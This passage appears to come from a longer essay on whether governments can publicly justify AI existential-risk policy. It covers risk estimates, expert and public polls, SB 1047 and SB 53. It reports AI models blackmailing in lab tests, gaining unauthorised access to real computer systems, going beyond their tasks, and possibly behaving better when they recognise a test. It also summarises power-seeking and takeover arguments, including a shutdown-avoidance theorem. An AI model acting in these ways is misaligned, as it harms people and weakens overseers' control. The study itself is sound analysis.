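Taken strictly, the principle about reasonable people would rule out some sensible policies. In 1978 the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons, seven years before scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer. Chemists had published a theory of how the gases would damage the ozone layer, but manufacturers disputed it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the ban, because other chemists could test the theory. If they do, they accept that a state can act on a disputed claim, provided that citizens can check the reasons for it.

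The principle also leaves open who owes reasons to whom. Drug regulation puts the burden on the company, which has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict AI, and for that reason they discuss only why forecasters might overestimate the risk. People whom AI companies expose to the risk could reply that they are owed reasons too.

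Narayanan and Kapoor are right that past events are a poor basis for estimating existential risk from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these is much evidence of whether engineers could lose control of a superintelligence.

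A forecaster can make the problem easier by breaking the event into steps. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described in six steps how AI systems might take power from humanity by 2070, and gave each step a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. Thorstad (2026) reproduces the steps in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
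|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI agents at an affordable cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some unsafe agents seek power over people in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

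Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5 per cent, and he later raised his total to more than 10 per cent. The total still depends on personal judgements. Someone who puts the chance that safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones at 10 per cent instead of 40 gets 1.3 per cent. But six estimates are easier to defend in public than one, because a sceptic can see which step to reject and ask what evidence would change the estimate.

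Forecasters might also earn trust by being right about other things. To show why this fails for rare events, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so she greatly overstates very small risks. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster would score better.

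That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only on the rare events, and most of the noise cancels out. The test would then need about 150,000 questions, or about 1,500 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1 per cent. A research group could run a test of that size, but it would identify people who are good at forecasting dam failures or coups, and their skill might not carry over to superintelligence.

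### What expert surveys show

Narayanan and Kapoor think the best exercise of this kind was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. For months, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with training or a strong record in forecasting) tried to change each other's minds.

| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | A quarter of the group was at or below | Median | A quarter was at or above |
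|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few people changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites another study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and a sceptical group put it at 0.1 per cent, a 250-fold difference.

The answers also depend on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A different group of respondents estimated the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first.

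There are reasons to expect estimates of existential risk from AI to be too high. People who find AI alarming are more likely to study its dangers, and one popular scoring rule discourages forecasts of zero by imposing an infinite penalty if the event then happens. Other pressures push estimates down, since many AI researchers earn their living from the technology.

The surveys show that many informed people share the fear, which matters for public justification if a legislator takes it seriously. But they do not establish whether the chance is nearer to 0.3 per cent or to 30 per cent.

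### Acting without an exact number

Leaving AI alone is also a policy that a government must justify to the public, because the government still enforces the companies' contracts, approves their data centres and lets them expose everybody to whatever danger exists. It does not follow that inaction and prohibition need equal proof, and most liberals think a state needs better reasons for stopping people than for leaving them alone.

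A government does not need to know the exact probability of a catastrophe before it takes precautions. A measure is worth its cost if that probability is greater than *C*/(*rH*), where *C* is the cost of the measure, *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do, and *r* is the share of the risk that the measure removes.

American agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $13 million, so the deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of about $4,400 trillion. Suppose a disclosure law costs $1 billion and removes 1 per cent of the risk of extinction. It would be worth having if that risk were above about 1 in 44,000. A ban that cost $10 trillion in lost growth and removed half the risk would be worth having only if the risk were above about 1 in 220, or 0.45 per cent.

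With these invented costs and effects, both measures pass at the AI experts' median of 3 per cent. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, the ban narrowly fails, but the disclosure law would pass even if the superforecasters had overestimated the risk a hundredfold. The risk estimate, which nobody can justify, therefore matters far more to the case for the ban than to the case for the disclosure law.

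Narayanan and Kapoor distrust calculations like this because they resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is a reason to believe in God. Counting only living Americans, rather than the 100 trillion future people Huemer counts, avoids the worst of this problem. The calculation also assumes that the measure helps, but a ban could increase the danger if it drove development to a less careful country. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, so by their own standard it needs much better support before a government relies on it.

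They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates of existential risk and do some good even if that risk is negligible. A disclosure law could qualify, because information about AI models also helps people guard against fraud and cyberattacks.

Lohn, who works at a Georgetown University research centre, suggests that officials ask experts for more than one number. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you have firm evidence for a star on one side in six. Lohn calls this 1/6 the Belief. The three unseen sides could have stars too, which would make four, and Lohn calls 4/6 the Plausibility. Someone asked for a single probability of rolling a star might say 1/3, which wouldn't show how much she doesn't know.

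An expert who gives catastrophe a 25 per cent chance may have a great deal of evidence or almost none. In one of Lohn's examples of an expert with almost none, Belief is 0.001 and Plausibility is 0.997. For a legislature, strong evidence of danger can justify stopping an activity, while a wide gap between Belief and Plausibility is mainly a reason to find out more.

### Arguments for and against worrying

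Carlsmith's six steps provide a philosophical argument as well as estimates, and the argument relies on the instrumental convergence thesis. Thorstad accepts that power would help an AI system achieve many different goals, but he thinks this does not show that the system would pursue power, or that it would pursue enough to disempower humanity for good. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people.

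Defenders of the argument reply that training often produces goals nobody wanted. Researchers trained one AI agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad answers that many of these examples involve very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

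Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, an agent that lets people switch it off has one future, while an agent that stays on has many, so most goals it might have would favour staying on. Thorstad objects that training does not hand out goals at random. He has more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but that does not make him likely to harm her. The same reasoning also oddly implies that if engineers added a large network of harmless states in which an agent could count sheep for ever, most agents would go there and stay.

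GPT-4o's answer is the weakest part of Thorstad's case, because it shows only what a model writes when asked a moral question. In 2026 more capable models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, although such models can readily explain why people shouldn't do that. Those incidents fell far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, so his main objection still stands. But that objection applies only to AI systems that seek power, and someone could use AI to make a plague even if the AI did not seek power.

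Popular arguments for dismissing the danger also have gaps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three of them in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One, which they call the Distraction Argument, is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is doing now, because it attracts investment, lets company heads dominate policy debates and turns politicians' attention to the future.

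Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the causal claims. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. Extra investment could also pay for work on present harms. One of them, Risto Uuk, is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, though that does not affect their reasoning. A lack of evidence for distraction does not prove that it never happens. Britain's AI institute, for example, dropped its work on bias, but it did so to concentrate on crime and weapons, not extinction.

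A legislator who read both papers would lack proof that AI will try to take power but would have no good reason to ignore the possibility.

### Laboratory tests and real incidents

Experiments can show how existing AI systems behave. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog simulate invented situations in which an AI agent's failure would do harm, and watch what the models do. In earlier tests, leading models took harmful actions in scenarios that involved blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. Such tests can prove that a behaviour is possible but cannot show how common it is, because the researchers look for situations likely to produce it, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere.

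Governments run tests too. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release about the institute's first report on trends in AI, UK ministers promised to put "evidence, not speculation" at the heart of their thinking. In December 2026, researchers at the institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended, and that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than expected. These results bear on whether anyone would notice a loss of control in time, but not on how likely one is. *Flying blind into the AI age*, by the Oxford researchers Osborne and Barez (2026), argues that better tools for measuring AI safety are urgently needed.

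By then there was also evidence from outside the laboratory. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) lists incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gained access to other organisations' computers without permission. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its tests went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

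Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases involving its Claude models. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the models to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one model stopped its attack when it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise. The models seemed to be trying to complete their tasks, not pursuing goals of their own.

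In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as models submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and judged their impact minimal. Anthropic was assessing its own product and did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request.

The rate of these incidents depends almost entirely on which transcripts, or records of what a model did, count as comparable. Anthropic found three of its four cases among about 141,000 transcripts from cyber tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of 1 in 47,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four cases at that level of severity, a rate of 1 in 120 million. The problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raise about extinction therefore arises even for events that have happened.

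The incidents prove that AI systems sometimes do harmful things nobody asked for, and that ordinary human error can remove the barriers around them. They do not prove that any system wanted power for itself or could have killed large numbers of people. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current systems, not the future ones people fear.

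The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and whose second edition came out in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose rules that turn out to be useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave them unprepared.

### California asks for empirical grounds

California's legislature faced this dilemma in 2024, when it passed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risks that OpenAI opposed. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Thorstad describes it as aimed largely at hypothetical existential risks. But its definition of critical harm included attacks that did $500 million of damage, which is far short of extinction, so a legislator could have voted for it out of fear of a cyberattack on the power grid.

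Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that a model's size was a poor guide to its danger and that the bill ignored where people would use the model. He also said he would not accept a solution without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Yet he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he was asking for evidence other than a catastrophe. He may have had political reasons too, since several Democratic members of Congress had opposed the bill.

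Newsom turned to a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. Their report, published in June 2025, counted simulations, hostile testing and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harm that had already happened. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause great damage. They also noted that tobacco companies had known more about the dangers of smoking than they told the public. If companies hold most of the evidence, a government that demands evidence before it requires disclosure may never get any. The group recommended publishing more information, protecting whistle-blowers, having outsiders run tests and setting up a system for reporting incidents.

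On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, the narrower bill that Anthropic had endorsed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Companies write one, follow it and publish an edited copy | Large companies publish one and follow it |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
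| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Power to shut a model down | Companies must have it | No requirement |
| Releasing a model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No such rule |

The lawmakers kept most of the measures that produce information and dropped the one that could have blocked a release. That choice fits the evidence available in 2025, but the law has a gap. Companies must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so they probably did not have to report several of the 2026 cases, in which nobody was hurt. Those cases are some of the best evidence a state could have, because they show what goes wrong before anyone dies.

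### How much proof each measure needs

A government should need more proof for a measure that costs more, coerces people more or is harder to undo, and less for one that produces evidence.

| Measure | Main costs | How easily a government could undo it | What the government should have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Staff time and some commercial secrets | Easily | A serious danger is plausible, and companies hold information about it |
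| Audits | Fees, and outsiders' access to valuable models | Easily | Companies' own checks miss things |
| Licensing | Delay, and an advantage for large firms | With difficulty, once an agency and its licensees depend on it | Particular abilities could cause mass harm, and tests can detect them |
| Pause | Lost time, while rivals may catch up | Easily, if it has an end date | A specific warning sign that developers cannot fix while they carry on |
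| Permanent ban | All the benefits of the technology, and the cost of enforcement | With great difficulty | No realistic safeguard would work, and the ban would reduce the danger |

The case for disclosure was already strong by late 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed an incident on 21 July, and that the search uncovered three more. The White House now requires disclosure, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026).

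There was also good evidence for audits. Anthropic's first search missed a case, which its staff later found while preparing transcripts for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. At OpenAI, nearly two weeks passed before anyone noticed that agents had reached the internet. Both companies had strong reasons to find such problems but still missed them for a time.

Licensing is harder to judge. An agency that refuses a licence has to tell dangerous models from safe ones, and Taylor and colleagues' findings suggest that this is becoming more difficult. Legislators could start with abilities that scientists know how to test, such as giving useful help to someone making a biological weapon. A licence for "general intelligence" would give officials wide discretion and leave companies with little idea of what they had to prove.

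The more a pause stops, the more evidence it needs. After its August incident, the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its security, and it had resumed most of its testing by the beginning of October. One failure was enough to justify that pause. A six-month halt across a whole industry would need evidence of a fault that the leading systems share, because it would also stop companies that had done nothing wrong.

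As of December 2026, nobody had enough evidence to justify a permanent ban on superintelligence. Experts' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of hundreds, the main argument about power-seeking had a gap, and no incident had come close to causing mass death. Supporters of a ban can answer that extinction is also permanent, and that forbidding a system that doesn't exist yet takes little from anyone today. That is a good reason to require developers to prove that a superintelligence would be safe before they build it. But such a law would be a licence with a very high standard rather than a permanent ban, because a developer could one day meet the standard.

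One objection to grading measures in this way is that the least restrictive ones are easy to justify partly because they do so little. A published safety plan does not prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, and proof that a licence was necessary might arrive only after such a system exists. Legislators can shorten the delay by deciding in advance which findings would trigger the next measure. SB 53, for instance, could have required outside audits of any company whose models had twice accessed other people's computers without permission.

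## Whether the public grants the authority

Evidence that convinces a careful legislator may not convince most voters, and voters may also demand a law on much weaker evidence. Because security authority consists in recognition, a government needs people to accept both that the danger is real and that the government should deal with it. People can believe one without the other. For example, they may agree that AI is dangerous but doubt that the government is competent to deal with it.

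Opinion polls are the main evidence of whether a government has this kind of perceived legitimacy. Most of the detailed 2026 polls on AI are American.

### How many people fear extinction

A Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026 asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned. The poll sampled 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026).

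Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, concludes from the combined 73 per cent that most Americans believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a weak belief, because someone who put the chance at one in a thousand could hold it and honestly be "somewhat concerned".

Fewer people agree when the question is worded more firmly. YouGov found that 41 per cent of Americans were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, although the question covered every technology, not only AI. In a poll for the magazine The Argument, 27 per cent of voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports the results of a poll on the size of the risk, which the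 polling firm Public First ran for Politico.

| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Sample | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults, online | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
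| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |

Timing may explain some of the gap, because the two September polls followed the public warnings from Anthropic's researchers.

Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. Roser compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI and excludes opt-in polls, which people can sign up for themselves. In one opt-in poll, 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 per cent did. Negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. In the one by Pew, which questioned 3,488 adults in June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The ratio was about two to one in 2021.

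The fear of extinction has also become more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who worry that AI will end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45 to 44 per cent. If this trend continues, a law against superintelligence could come to look like one party's project.

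Americans are also unusually gloomy about AI. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about it in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). If the American government proposed a treaty on superintelligence, it would therefore be negotiating with countries whose citizens may see much less need for one.

### What people want the government to do

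Support for regulation is broader than fear of extinction. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent opposed this. In the same poll, 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of AI, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026).

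These questions involve little sacrifice. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 per cent of the 2,140 adults surveyed by the AP-NORC Center on 24–28 September said AI was developing too fast. For them, slower development would be a benefit of regulation rather than a sacrifice. A question that mentioned more expensive medicines or lost investment would better test how much people would give up for safety.

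Support for a halt depends heavily on the alternatives offered. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits, 48 per cent chose the pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. A politician could truthfully cite any of these figures, but Quinnipiac's is probably the best guide to what people prefer, because it let them choose a slowdown instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

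People also want regulation for many reasons besides extinction. Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, and 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, against 33 per cent for AI agents acting on their own. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important aim for the government, and almost as many said the same of protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. He mentioned *Terminator*, a film in which robots try to kill everybody, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job. A government that treated the 86 per cent as a mandate to prevent extinction would overstate what people had said.

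The same poll is awkward for politicians who justify a race with China in the public's name. Slightly fewer than half of Americans called competing with China highly important, while far more said the same of human control over AI.

### Whether people trust the government to do it

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65 per cent of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. They want the government to act but may not expect it to do so well.

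In the AP-NORC poll, 31 per cent approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. Asked which party would handle it better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent said they could trust neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better on AI. An NBC News poll of 1,000 voters had found similar distrust of both parties in the spring, according to The Washington Times (2026).

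These answers are mostly about the people currently in office. The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, or approval of what leaders are doing, from diffuse support, or attachment to the system of government itself. Perceived legitimacy is closer to diffuse support. A voter who thinks Trump is handling AI badly may still believe that Congress has the right to regulate it.

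When Fox News polled voters more directly about federal oversight of AI in 2026, only 36 per cent had at least some confidence in it. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement the figure was 57 per cent, although American conservatives have traditionally been wary of federal regulators. Confidence in a regulator seems to depend partly on who is president. That is a problem for any lasting power over AI, since people who trusted the government when it took the power may stop trusting it after the next election.

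Americans trust the companies even less. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of respondents to Public First's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe their own warnings, while 26 per cent saw the warnings as marketing. Many Americans therefore seem to accept that the warnings are sincere without trusting AI leaders to manage the danger.

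When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above AI companies. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found little agreement among voters about who should regulate AI, although 8 in 10 wanted a careful approach. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose compulsory safety standards over every alternative offered. The institute favours such standards, so its choice of alternatives deserves some suspicion, but the result matches Quinnipiac's.

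### Whether warnings of extinction change minds

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the Distraction Argument, which holds that warnings of extinction make people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 and recruited 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

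Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into groups. One read five news headlines, each with an opening passage, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms such as bias, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. The participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

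The existential headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and people in every group of the third experiment still thought those harms more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if all were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

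The experiments are good evidence that reading a few frightening headlines does not make people worry less about other dangers. They are weaker evidence about politics, because participants could rate every danger highly, whereas legislatures have limited time for debate and newspapers have limited space on the front page. All the participants were paid volunteers from one website, and they answered straight after reading. The headlines might also have a different effect now that AI agents have broken into real computer systems.

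There is much less evidence on whether such warnings increase support for government control. Hoes and Gilardi measured support for AI governance in their second experiment, but the article focuses on distraction and does not give the result in its main text. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, partly from tests of different messages, that extinction warnings have not produced sustained public pressure. They think this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot see what extinction by AI has to do with their own lives. They found that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. The team works for campaigning and communications groups, which want messages that work, though that also gives them a reason to drop the ones that fail.

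### The nuclear pattern and the 2026 midterms

People can expect a catastrophe without naming it among their country's biggest problems. Rendall noted this about nuclear war, and Howard Schuman and colleagues had already found it among Americans in *The Perceived Threat of Nuclear War, Salience, and Open Questions* (1986).

The Argument's poll suggests that AI had followed the same pattern by June 2026. Only 6 per cent of voters put AI among their top two issues, and 25 per cent thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. About 2 per cent thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two, or roughly 1 in 14 of those who thought it likely. Among other voters, about 1 in 18 ranked AI that high. Allowing for rounding, voters who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than others to treat AI as a leading issue.

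Jain describes these voters as not caring, but some may feel powerless. Theusch told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Voters are also used to judging politicians on prices and hospitals, and they have no obvious way to express concern about extinction on a ballot.

By the midterm elections that November, AI had become a campaign issue, but mostly for other reasons. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. The firm expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda. But the AI policy publication Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups that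 favour AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly.

The success of the safety groups is hard to interpret. Democrats won both houses by wide margins, so a group that had backed mostly Democrats would have done well whatever voters thought about AI. Campaign groups also like to back likely winners. The local ballot measures are better evidence because voters decided a specific question, but a vote against a data centre may be about noise, water or the view.

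AI followed the nuclear pattern on extinction, while its everyday effects attracted much more attention. Fear of fallout helped bring about a test ban that left the weapons in place. Anger about electricity bills could likewise lead to rules on data centres that do nothing about superintelligence. But it could also give legislators a reason to create an inspectorate that could later check for more serious dangers.

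### What majority opinion can justify

None of these polls settles whether a government has the right to act (its normative legitimacy), because a majority can be wrong about a danger or support unjust measures against it. If 73 per cent of a town were concerned that a neighbour might be an arsonist, the police would still need evidence to search the neighbour's house. The polls also do not amount to approval of any particular power, because someone who wants independent safety standards has not agreed to surveillance or to the ban that Sanders and Casar propose.

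Public indifference also would not excuse a government that did nothing. Turkey owed a duty to the people living beside the rubbish tip in Istanbul, whether or not they had ever thought about methane.

Public worry still gives a democratic government a reason to respond. People who live with a risk are entitled to know why their representatives accept it, and a government that considers the fear exaggerated can publish its evidence and argue its case. If the government ignores them, they may decide that it is serving somebody else. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told Ortutay and Sanders that the government was going to let AI companies "do whatever they want".

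Losing trust on one issue rarely brings down a state. Cold War governments kept their citizens' loyalty despite the nuclear danger, and low approval of Trump's handling of AI does not show that Americans have stopped accepting federal authority. Lost trust would do more immediate harm in a real emergency. If officials had to ask hospitals and banks to disconnect an AI system overnight, they would need people to believe them before anyone could check the evidence. That would be difficult for a government that had dismissed the danger for years or had already declared several emergencies in which nothing happened.
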